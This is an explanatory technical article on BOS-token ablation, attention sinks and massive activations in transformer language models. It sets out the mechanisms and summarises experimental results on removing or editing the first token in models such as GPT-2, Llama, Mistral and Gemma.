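# BOS-token ablation in language models: what it shows about neurons and attention heads, and when it misleads

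## What is the BOS token, and what does it mean to ablate it?

The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token is a symbol that stands for no word and that many language models process before the first word of a text. Many attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another, direct most of their attention to this first token when the text contains nothing they respond to. In BOS ablation, researchers use this behavior by forcing a head to attend only to the BOS token, which nearly switches the head off, and then recording what happens to the model's neurons and predictions. Other experiments with similar names answer different questions by deleting the BOS token from the input or altering what the model has computed at its position.

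### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them. The Qwen tokenizer, for example, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". *核心概念* ("Core concepts"), part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives this example and says an English token is roughly three to four characters long. Every token has an id number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

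Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token id with a long list of numbers, a vector called the embedding. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block reads the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Its additive structure makes ablation much easier, because a researcher can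 remove one term from the sum and keep the rest.

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* determine how strongly position *i* attends to position *j*. The value vector is what position *j* contributes when it receives attention. In symbols, with $q$, $k$ and $v$ for the three vectors, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and the head's output $h_i$ are

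$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, which brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. The formula for $A_{ij}$ is a softmax: it turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a head at the third position of a text has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it adds $W_O(0.7v_0 + 0.2v_1 + 0.1v_2)$ to the residual stream there.

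Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing. Both sums also stop at position *i*, a restriction called the causal mask, which keeps a token from attending to anything after it. The token at position zero, the first place in the sequence, can therefore attend only to itself, and every head's output there is $W_O v_0$, whatever the rest of the text contains. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that a BOS token at position zero thus carries no information about the input.

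Elhage and colleagues also point out that the formula has two separable parts. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it reads there and how it writes the result. An experimenter can therefore overwrite a head's attention weights without changing its value vectors, and BOS ablation depends on this.

The MLP has a simpler form. Given the residual stream $x$ at one position, it computes

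$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where the $b$ terms are learned constants and $\sigma$ is typically a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and presses negative ones close to zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, use the word "neuron" for one entry of the hidden vector between the two matrices. Each neuron has a row of input weights, by which it reads the residual stream, and a column of output weights, the direction in which it writes. To say that a neuron fires is to say that its entry is large. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which makes 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Researchers label them by layer and index, counting from zero, so neuron 11.2378 sits in the last of GPT-2 Small's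 12 layers.

One more operation complicates the tidy picture of a sum. Before each block reads the residual stream, the model rescales it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and the shift and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

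$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

for a vector of $n$ entries, again with a learned scale on top. Under this rule a vector twice as long gives the same result, so that only the direction of the residual stream reaches the next block, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, note. There is a catch here for anyone running an ablation. Taking a large term out of the residual stream changes the divisor as well, and with it the strength at which later blocks read all the remaining terms.

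After the last layer, the model normalises once more, multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities with a final softmax.

### Which models have a BOS token

Whether a BOS token occupies position zero, the first position in a sequence, depends on the model and often on the software. According to Peng and colleagues, Llama and Mistral put a BOS token first in every sequence, while Qwen and Pythia do not. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists a begin-of-text token in this role for Llama 3.

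In the Hugging Face discussion *Is there no BOS token?*, viktoroo encoded the word "test" with two tokenizers. Llama 3's returned two ids, 128000 for the BOS token and 1985 for the word. The tokenizer of SmolLM2, a small model with an architecture based on Llama's, returned only 2129, the id for the word. So researchers can't infer from a model's architecture which token is at position zero.

Models without a leading BOS token also differ from one another. Qwen has no BOS token. Its developers pack several documents into one training sequence, with an end-of-text marker after each, and put no fixed token at the front. Pythia's vocabulary contains a BOS token, but its tokenizer does not add it, as *In-Context Fixation* (2026) records. In GPT-2, the BOS token is also the end-of-text marker (id 50256), as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) mentions. Hugging Face's GPT-2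 tokenizer leaves it off by default, so "Hello world" becomes just 15496 and 995.

TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and changing a model's activations, puts a BOS token in front of any text it tokenizes by default. It makes exceptions for a few models, but does this even for some models that were not trained with a BOS token. According to the library's documentation, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, heads often use the first position as a resting position, so information about the token there tends to get lost, and adding a dummy token seems to give better results. Two people can therefore run GPT-2 on the same sentence, using the default settings of different libraries, and study different inputs, one with the BOS token at position zero and the other with the word "Hello" there.

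Even for Llama, adding the BOS token is only a default. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports its main experiments on Llama 2 without the BOS token and covers the version with it in an appendix. A finding about "the first token" may therefore concern either the BOS token or whichever word came first, and a reader has to check which.

### Ablation as an experiment

A head's attention weights show where it reads from, but not whether anything later in the model depends on its output. Ablation tests this by disabling one component, running the model on the same text and measuring what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the use of ablation on heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little to its accuracy.

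A component's output is a vector, and disabling the component means putting some other vector in its place. The choice of replacement has consequences.

- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with zeros.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with the component's average output over some reference text.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with the output that the same component produces on a different input.

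*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect the rest of a model to treat a zero output as "nothing". If a component's output is never close to zero in ordinary use, setting it to zero gives later components an unusual input, which *Circuit Breaking* (2023) presents as a reason to prefer mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) provides some experimental support for this concern. It cut models down to the components needed for a single task, and had to keep more components to maintain good performance when it used zero ablation. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later, relevant ones inputs unlike any they received in training.

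The mean also has a weakness, because an average over thousands of texts may be a vector that no single text would produce. Resampling avoids this by using a real output from another text, but it also brings in information from that text.

For a single neuron, mean ablation is easy to write down. Stolfo and colleagues replace the final residual stream $x$ with

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

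where $n_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* on the current text, $\bar{n}_i$ its average, and $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ its output weights. The ablation shifts the residual stream along one direction, by exactly the amount that the neuron had departed from its usual level.

Ablation experiments can differ in how they treat position zero. For mean ablation, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a separate average for each token position, computed over 20,000 samples. Its zero ablation starts at position 1, which leaves a component's output at position zero intact. Zeroing every position, including the first, is a different experiment, though it is also called zero ablation.

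### Three interventions on BOS

BOS ablation instead replaces a head's output with what the head would produce if all its attention went to the BOS token. The BOS token itself stays in the input, and its internal state does not change.

In BOS removal, a researcher runs the model on the text without its BOS token, or with another token in its place. Peng and colleagues do this with several Llama and Mistral models. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) instead swaps the BOS token with the sixteenth token of the sequence, so the BOS token stays in the input but is no longer at position zero. The swap was possible in only three of the paper's five models, because the tokenizers of the other two, a Qwen and a Pythia model, don't add a BOS token. Removal is imprecise because it affects every head at once. Simply deleting the token also shifts each remaining token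 one position earlier, which puts the first word of the text at position zero.

BOS-state editing keeps the BOS token in place and changes its activations partway through the model. Zhu and colleagues, for example, lift the causal mask for the BOS token alone, at one chosen layer, while the model processes the prompt. BOS can then attend to the whole prompt, and the heads at that layer write a weighted mixture of the prompt's value vectors into its residual stream. In the layers above, any token that attends to BOS picks up some of this information. The edit also made later heads attend less to BOS and more to the words of the prompt.

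| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS ablation | The attention weights of one or more chosen heads, which all go to BOS | The text, the other heads in the same layer, the internal state of BOS | Does a neuron or a prediction depend on what this head reads from other tokens? |
| BOS removal | The input: no BOS token, or a different token at position zero | The model's weights; the researcher overwrites no activation | How far does the model's behaviour depend on having BOS at position zero? |
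| BOS-state editing | The activations at the BOS position, from a chosen layer onward | The text and every layer before the edit | Does it matter to later tokens what BOS carries? |

From here on, each name has the meaning given in the table. "BOS ablation" means forcing a head to attend to BOS, not deleting the token.

### The question behind the experiments

A neuron fires when the residual stream points along its input weights. The residual stream is a sum, so multiplying each term by those weights gives each earlier head's direct contribution, if the normalisation stays fixed. But a head in layer 5 also changes the outputs of heads and neurons in layers 6 to 10, which in turn affect a neuron in layer 11. To measure both the direct and indirect effects, a researcher has to disable the head and run the model again.

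Stolfo and colleagues, for example, studied neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small, whose activation rises when a passage of text repeats itself. They suspected that this rise was caused by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They applied BOS ablation to three such heads, individually and in combination, and recorded the neuron's activation each time. Like most experiments that use BOS ablation of heads to study a neuron, theirs aimed to find out what makes the neuron fire and which heads supply that signal.

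## Why do attention heads attend to the first token?

Forcing an induction head to attend to BOS puts it into a state that most heads enter without any intervention. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common that state is in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they averaged the attention that positions in a short text, typically 64 tokens, give to position zero, and counted the head as having an attention sink if the average exceeded 0.3. Attention spread evenly over the available tokens would give an average of about 0.07. The share of heads with a sink, called the sink rate, was 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. Strings of random tokens lowered the two Llama figures only to 90% and 91%, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means.

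Researchers described the pattern before it was called an "attention sink", a term that comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Vig and Belinkov called it "null attention" in 2019, and that Clark and colleagues described a "no-op" in BERT the same year. BERT has no causal mask, and many of its heads favoured a separator token or punctuation marks well away from the start. A survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sink in Transformers*, covered more than 200 studies.

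### The softmax calculation

The most common explanation starts from the softmax, which forces even a head that finds nothing relevant to attend somewhere.

Suppose a head at the hundredth position can attend to BOS and 99 other tokens. Call the quantity inside the exponential, $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}$, the score. BOS has a score of 8, and the other tokens, which are all irrelevant to this head, have scores of 0. Since $e^8 \approx 2981$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weight on BOS is

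$$A_{\text{BOS}} = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 99} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 0.968$$

If BOS has an attention score of 8 and the 99 other tokens each score 0, BOS takes 96.8% of the attention and each other token gets about 0.03%. If one of those tokens matches what the head looks for and scores 10 instead, its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + e^{8} + 98)$, or about 88%, and BOS drops to 12% although its score is unchanged. The BOS score therefore works as a threshold. A token that scores 5 is well above the background but still gets less than 5% of the attention.

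Without BOS, the idle head has 99 equal scores, so it puts about 1% of its attention on each token and writes the average of their value vectors into the residual stream. A matching token would get 99.6% of the attention without BOS, compared with 88% with it. BOS therefore takes a little attention away from a matching token, but it keeps the head from writing an average when no token matches.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax head needs this arrangement for one simple kind of task. In the task, a single trigger token appears somewhere in the sequence. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS, at the trigger, and zero at every other position. The theorem covers models with one attention layer. As such a model's worst-case error approaches zero, its attention to BOS at every non-trigger position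 must approach 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a non-trigger position gives a noticeable share of its attention to ordinary tokens. The output there must still be zero, so the value matrix must map those tokens to nearly zero. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it must output the tokens' average, and it cannot recover that average from vectors that are nearly zero. BOS carries no content, so the head can give it a value of zero without losing information. For deeper models, the guarantee is only that at least one layer attends almost entirely to BOS at some non-trigger position.

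The sink is no longer necessary when attention weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero at once, solves the same task with no attention on BOS. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in trained language models of up to a billion parameters when they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention without normalisation.

Smaller changes to the softmax have had weaker effects. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* compared three models of 160 million parameters. One used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which is equivalent to adding an invisible token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. This model still relied somewhat on its first few tokens as sinks. In the worked example above, the invisible token would receive only 1% of an idle head's attention, so a head would have to learn strongly negative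 scores for all irrelevant tokens before the extra 1 could help. Putting a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text worked much better.

### Why attending to BOS is nearly a no-op

In the idle case above, the head writes

$$W_O\,(0.968\, v_{\text{BOS}} + 0.032\, \bar{v})$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value vector of the other 99 tokens. If $v_{\text{BOS}}$ were as long as any other value vector, the head would add a sizeable constant to the residual stream at every idle position. The output is close to zero only if $v_{\text{BOS}}$ is short.

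The first token's value vectors are usually short. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that they were much shorter than the average for other tokens, even though the first token's residual stream vector was far longer.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and BOS's was the shortest. The head therefore behaves like an if-else statement, making a large update after an apostrophe and almost no update otherwise. Barbero and colleagues call the second case an "approximate no-op".

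Whether a head attends mostly to the first token can also depend on the kind of text. Ran-Milo cites a head that Guo and colleagues documented in Llama 2 7B in 2024. It attends almost only to the first token on Wikipedia articles but has varied attention patterns on code.

All of this depends on the value vector at position zero, which each head computes with its own value matrix. The softmax does not force that vector to be short, and some heads write something useful when they attend to BOS.

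### How position zero gets a fixed vector

In the worked example, BOS was given a score of 8. A real model has to produce a high score for position zero in many heads, whatever the text, and most models do so even when the token there is not BOS. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each item in a model's vocabulary at position zero and looked for massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items developed them. The share was above 98% in all seven models tested, including four Qwen models, which have no BOS token. The same items rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

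So the model must be able to detect the position itself, and the causal mask provides a way. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes experiments with small attention-only networks, trained without positional encoding on sequences in which position carried no information. Sinks formed on the first token under a causal mask, and on all of the first few tokens under a prefix mask, which lets those tokens attend to one another.

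Peng and colleagues traced how Llama models exploit the mask, and named the mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit. It occupies the first two layers. Because of the mask, the attention output at position zero is a single unmixed value vector, while every later position gets a weighted average. Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. In a simplified model, Peng and colleagues assume value vectors of length 1 that each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with one common direction and are otherwise random. The expected squared length of the attention output $c$ is then

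$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. At position zero the only weight is 1, and the length is 1. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 99 tokens, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the length is about 0.51. (This is also why the idle head without BOS is a nuisance: the average it writes is far from zero.)

The measured gap is smaller. In Llama 3.1 8B without its BOS token, the length of the first layer's attention output was 0.87 at position zero, 0.82 at position one and 0.59 at position 64. Length alone probably doesn't identify position zero, since it differs by only 6% between the first two positions.

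Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, call the signal a "variance discrepancy". They ran random tokens through Llama 2 7B and measured how much the attention output at each position varied between sequences. It varied most at position zero, where nothing averages the differences away. Peng and colleagues say instead that the unmixed output keeps a steadier direction across inputs. But their own simplified model supports Li and colleagues on this point, because averages of many such vectors all lie close to the common direction, while single vectors scatter around it. Both groups attribute the signal to the lack of mixing, and they agree on what the MLPs do next.

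Li and colleagues tested the cause by blocking the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and that token became a new sink. It also became a sink when they left the mask unchanged and amplified the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink. This multiplication lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so a large attention output is not enough to create a sink.

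The early MLPs then amplify the signal. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that in the layers responsible, the two readings use nearly parallel weights. For a coordinate $k$ with a massive activation, the MLP's output is then roughly

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ is one trigger direction shared by all the affected coordinates and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the match with $s$ quadruples the output. Most tokens hardly match at all. At position zero, where attention reduces to the same fixed linear map in every text, the residual stream reliably turns towards $s$.

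In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the MLP of the second layer. Li and colleagues located individual neurons there, including a few with exceptionally large input weights, which they call "super neurons." Neuron 7890 fires strongly at position zero and barely at all elsewhere. Most of its output weights are close to zero, so it mainly affects a handful of coordinates, notably 2533.

The massive activation stays in the residual stream through the middle of the model. According to Sun and colleagues, later blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those coordinates, until one or a few blocks near the end cancel the activation by adding the opposite value.

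When the next layer normalises a vector that has a few enormous entries, the other entries shrink almost to nothing. Li and colleagues measured coordinate 2533 after this step at about 260 times the average size of the entries. The resulting vector is nearly the same whatever word was at position zero. Peng and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, where the position-zero vectors of different texts had cosine similarities close to 1 after two layers.

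Because the first token's vector is constant, its key is constant too, and each head can learn queries that point towards it. Gu and colleagues split the attention score into the lengths of the query and key and the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the first token's key was unusually short, but the angle was small enough to make the score high anyway. The first token's value vector is also constant. It depends almost entirely on the few rows of the value matrix that multiply the massive coordinates, so training can make it small without affecting the head's values for other tokens.

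Peng and colleagues add a reason why the arrangement survives training. If an update shifts the position-zero vector $x$ by a small amount $\delta x$, the normalised vector changes by about

$$\frac{\delta x_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where $\delta x_\perp$ is the part of the shift at right angles to $x$ and $r(x)$ is the divisor in RMSNorm. The larger the vector, the less any update can turn it.

When Gu and colleagues fed models one token over and over, the first-token sink rate fell to zero in Llama and Mistral models. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every position looks unmixed and develops massive activations, and attention spreads across them all. In GPT-2 XL the rate fell only to 62%, which suggests that GPT-2 has another mechanism that distinguishes the first position.

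### The GPT-2 route

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, the positional embedding, to the token's embedding before the first layer. Position zero therefore differs from the others before any attention is computed. GPT-2's queries also include a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, which Llama models lack. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 Small to the positional embedding, the query bias and the first-layer MLP.

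That MLP turns the positional embedding of position zero into a vector with massive activations at three coordinates (138, 378 and 447). In later layers, the key matrices map this vector to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. Multiplying out the score gives several terms, one of which is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

with $x_j$ the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_K$ the key matrix. This term doesn't depend on the token that is attending. It raises the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query, and it is exceptionally large for position zero.

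To check each link, Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled it on 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code. They then measured the average attention in the later layers from tokens in the second half of each text to position zero.

| Change made to GPT-2 | Average attention to position zero |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Token embedding at position zero set to zero | 0.561 |
| Positional embedding replaced by that of the next position | 0.017 |
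| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Key weights for the three massive coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

The positional embedding is by far the most important component, and the identity of the first token hardly matters. Removing the query bias leaves almost half of the attention to the first token in place, so other components must also contribute, as the paper acknowledges.

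None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and others have no positional encoding. Even the early MLP can be replaced. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with attention layers in place of its MLPs, and 74% of its heads had sinks, with massive activations building up gradually over several layers. Peng and colleagues conclude that Mistral's sink relies on the embedding of the BOS token itself, because the model's sliding attention window soon moves past the first position. A result about BOS in one model family may therefore not hold in another. Because models form sinks in such different ways, Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that sinks meet some common need, but they don't claim to know what it is.

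### What the sink is for

On the simplest account, a head needs a way to output almost nothing, and it can do this by attending to a token with a high score and a tiny value vector. The softmax arithmetic, Ran-Milo's theorem and the apostrophe head all support this account, as does an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They trained models in which each head's output is multiplied by a gate computed from the current residual stream, so the gate can turn the head off directly. The sink rate fell from 46% to 6%, with no loss in prediction quality. When the gate did not depend on the text, the sink rate was still 41%.

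Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads help the whole network by slowing what they call over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many rounds of averaging the tokens' vectors tend to become alike. They bound how strongly a change to token $i$ can affect the final vector of token $j$. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers and adds up the results, so putting weight on BOS makes the other routes weaker. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more when BOS was missing.

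If this explanation is right, models that mix more information between tokens should have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters at different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and common at long ones. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. That comparison is weaker evidence, because models of different sizes differ in more than their depth.

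Sun and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the over-mixing explanation. Their 7-billion-parameter models had nearly the same sink rate at a maximum context of 256 tokens (42%) as at 4,096 (46%). When they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, the rate fell to 13%, although over-mixing should be worst in those conditions. They conclude that sinks mainly let heads that rely on nearby words ignore distant ones, which matters when a model must handle both short and long contexts. Their results at short contexts may differ from Barbero's because of scale, since Barbero's models were much smaller and were trained on a twentieth as much text. But the drop under long-context training remains a problem for over-mixing as the main explanation. The gate experiment can't settle the matter, because a gate that lets a head contribute nothing also stops it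 from mixing.

A third account treats position zero as a store of implicit parameters. Its vector is nearly the same for every text, so its key and value act like learned constants. Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a bias added to a head's keys, which absorbs attention and contributes little to the output. This account adds to the idea of a resting place by explaining how a head can raise or lower its threshold depending on the current token. The score of BOS is the product of a fixed key and a query that changes from token to token. The account is compatible with the other two because it describes how the sink works and leaves open what it is for.

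### Massive activations and sinks can come apart

In Llama-style models, massive activations and attention sinks occur together, usually on the same tokens, and in the circuit described above, one causes the other. Sun and colleagues tested whether that link is necessary by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

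| Training setup | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama design | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function applied to each entry | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Each head's output gated by the current residual stream | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

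Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. These models still used the first token as a fixed reference point, but by some other means. Training on long contexts alone had the opposite effect, with activations ten times larger than in the standard model and far fewer sinks. Massive activations are therefore one way to build a sink, which the usual normalisation makes easy, and a model can have either without much of the other. Before a BOS ablation, a huge vector at the first position is poor evidence that a particular head uses the first token as a sink. Establishing that requires checking the head's attention pattern and value vector.

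## What changes when the BOS token is removed or altered?

When the BOS token is deleted, most of the attention sink usually remains, because the token that moves into position zero becomes the new sink. But in some models the sink at position zero disappears, and in a few the predictions also become much worse. The outcome seems to depend largely on what was at position zero during training.

### Removal and training

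Barbero and colleagues tested this by training several Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters, each on 30 billion tokens. Training pipelines usually join documents end to end and cut them into fixed-length pieces, here 2,048 tokens. A piece often starts in the middle of a document, so position zero can hold any token. The models differed in whether BOS was absent, came before each document, or came at the start of every piece. Some also used a mask that stopped tokens from attending to other documents. The table gives sink rates and losses on 100 validation texts. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

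| BOS in training | Attention across documents | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Always first in the piece | Yes | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Before each document | No | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Always first in the piece | No | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

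(In the first row, the end-of-document marker served as BOS at test time.)

In the model trained with BOS always in first position, removing it eliminated the attention sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The model trained without BOS barely changed. The model trained with BOS before each document lost some of its sinks but very little accuracy.

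A likely reason is that a BOS token that always comes first makes the sink easy for the model to identify. Its embedding is the same every time, so the model doesn't have to learn to recognise position zero by other means. When BOS is missing, no token gets a high attention score, and the idle heads write averages of value vectors into the residual stream. This happens in most heads and in every layer, so later blocks receive inputs unlike any in training.

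### Why Llama and Mistral react differently

Peng and colleagues removed BOS from released models and ran them on 1,024 web texts of at most 64 tokens.

| Model | Sink rate, all layers (with / without BOS) | Sink rate, third layer onward (with / without BOS) | Loss (with / without BOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% / 89.40% | 95.39% / 95.35% | 2.66 / 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32% / 79.49% | 91.53% / 90.85% | 3.22 / 3.32 |
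| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% / 1.87% | 87.91% / 1.92% | 2.44 / 2.39 |

The small overall drop in Llama's sink rate comes almost entirely from the first two layers. Peng and colleagues also give the rate for all layers but the first, so the rate in each early layer can be calculated by subtraction. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing BOS reduces the rate from about 37% to almost zero in the first layer and from about 99% to almost zero in the second. It makes no real difference from the third layer onward. This fits the two-layer circuit that builds a sink at position zero from the causal mask. Llama can detect the BOS embedding immediately, but without it the model needs two layers to detect the position.

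Mistral has no such fallback. Its sink at position zero nearly vanishes, and its loss even improves slightly.

Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how far back each model can attend. Llama uses full-context attention, so every later token can attend to position zero throughout training, and a sink tied to that position is always available. Mistral uses sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a limited number of preceding tokens. Position zero soon falls outside the window, so Mistral never develops a positional sink and relies on the BOS embedding. This explanation is incomplete, because a window that excludes position zero also excludes a BOS token at that position. It is more plausible if BOS tokens also appeared later in Mistral's training sequences, for instance at the start of each document.

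Peng's account also doesn't explain why Barbero's models lost their sinks even more completely than Mistral did when BOS was removed. Those models had full-context attention and a BOS token that every later token could attend to, so by Peng's reasoning they should have behaved like Llama.

The two results are compatible if a model's behavior without BOS depends on whether ordinary words ever occupied position zero in training. They never did in the models that collapsed. In the model trained with BOS before each document, many training sequences began mid-document, and that model kept a sink rate of 50% without BOS. Llama's training may have been similar, which would have favored learning both routes. Scale could also matter, because Barbero's models were far smaller than Llama and saw far less text. Training models of one size while varying the share of sequences that begin without BOS could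 separate these explanations.

Mistral probably still works without BOS because its sinks move to other tokens, which the sink rate at position zero can't detect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* provides some evidence for this. Setting the massive activations to zero in Mistral without BOS raised perplexity from 5.00 to 1.8 million, so some token was still carrying them and the model still depended on them. The paper also reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with BOS before every document, split its attention between the first token and the full stop when run without BOS.

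In another test, Peng and colleagues repeated the first token up to eight times. Eight BOS tokens raised the loss of Llama 3.2 1B from 3.22 to 3.92, while eight copies of the first word raised it only from 3.32 to 3.66. They conclude that position gives Llama a more stable sink than the BOS embedding does. But a run of eight BOS tokens is also a more unusual input than a repeated word, which could account for some of the difference.

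### Gemma without BOS

Removing the BOS token does little harm to most models on longer texts. *A Refined Analysis* measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in contexts of 4,096 tokens, or 1,024 for GPT-2.

| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 9.07 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
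| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |

Llama 3.2 1B does no worse here, although its loss rose by 0.10 on Peng's short texts. The harm may fall mainly on the first few words, which make up a larger share of a short text.

Gemma 7B and the two Gemma 2 models were exceptions, with no massive activations at all once BOS was removed. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 7B's token vectors are already long when they leave the embedding layer. The model creates its attention sink by shortening all the other vectors instead of lengthening the BOS vector. If it identifies BOS by its embedding, no vector stays long when BOS is absent.

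Barbero and colleagues also used Gemma 7B to study how removing BOS affects the mixing of information. They compared the attention maps of four heads and found that attention was sharply concentrated with BOS but spread much more smoothly over many words without it.

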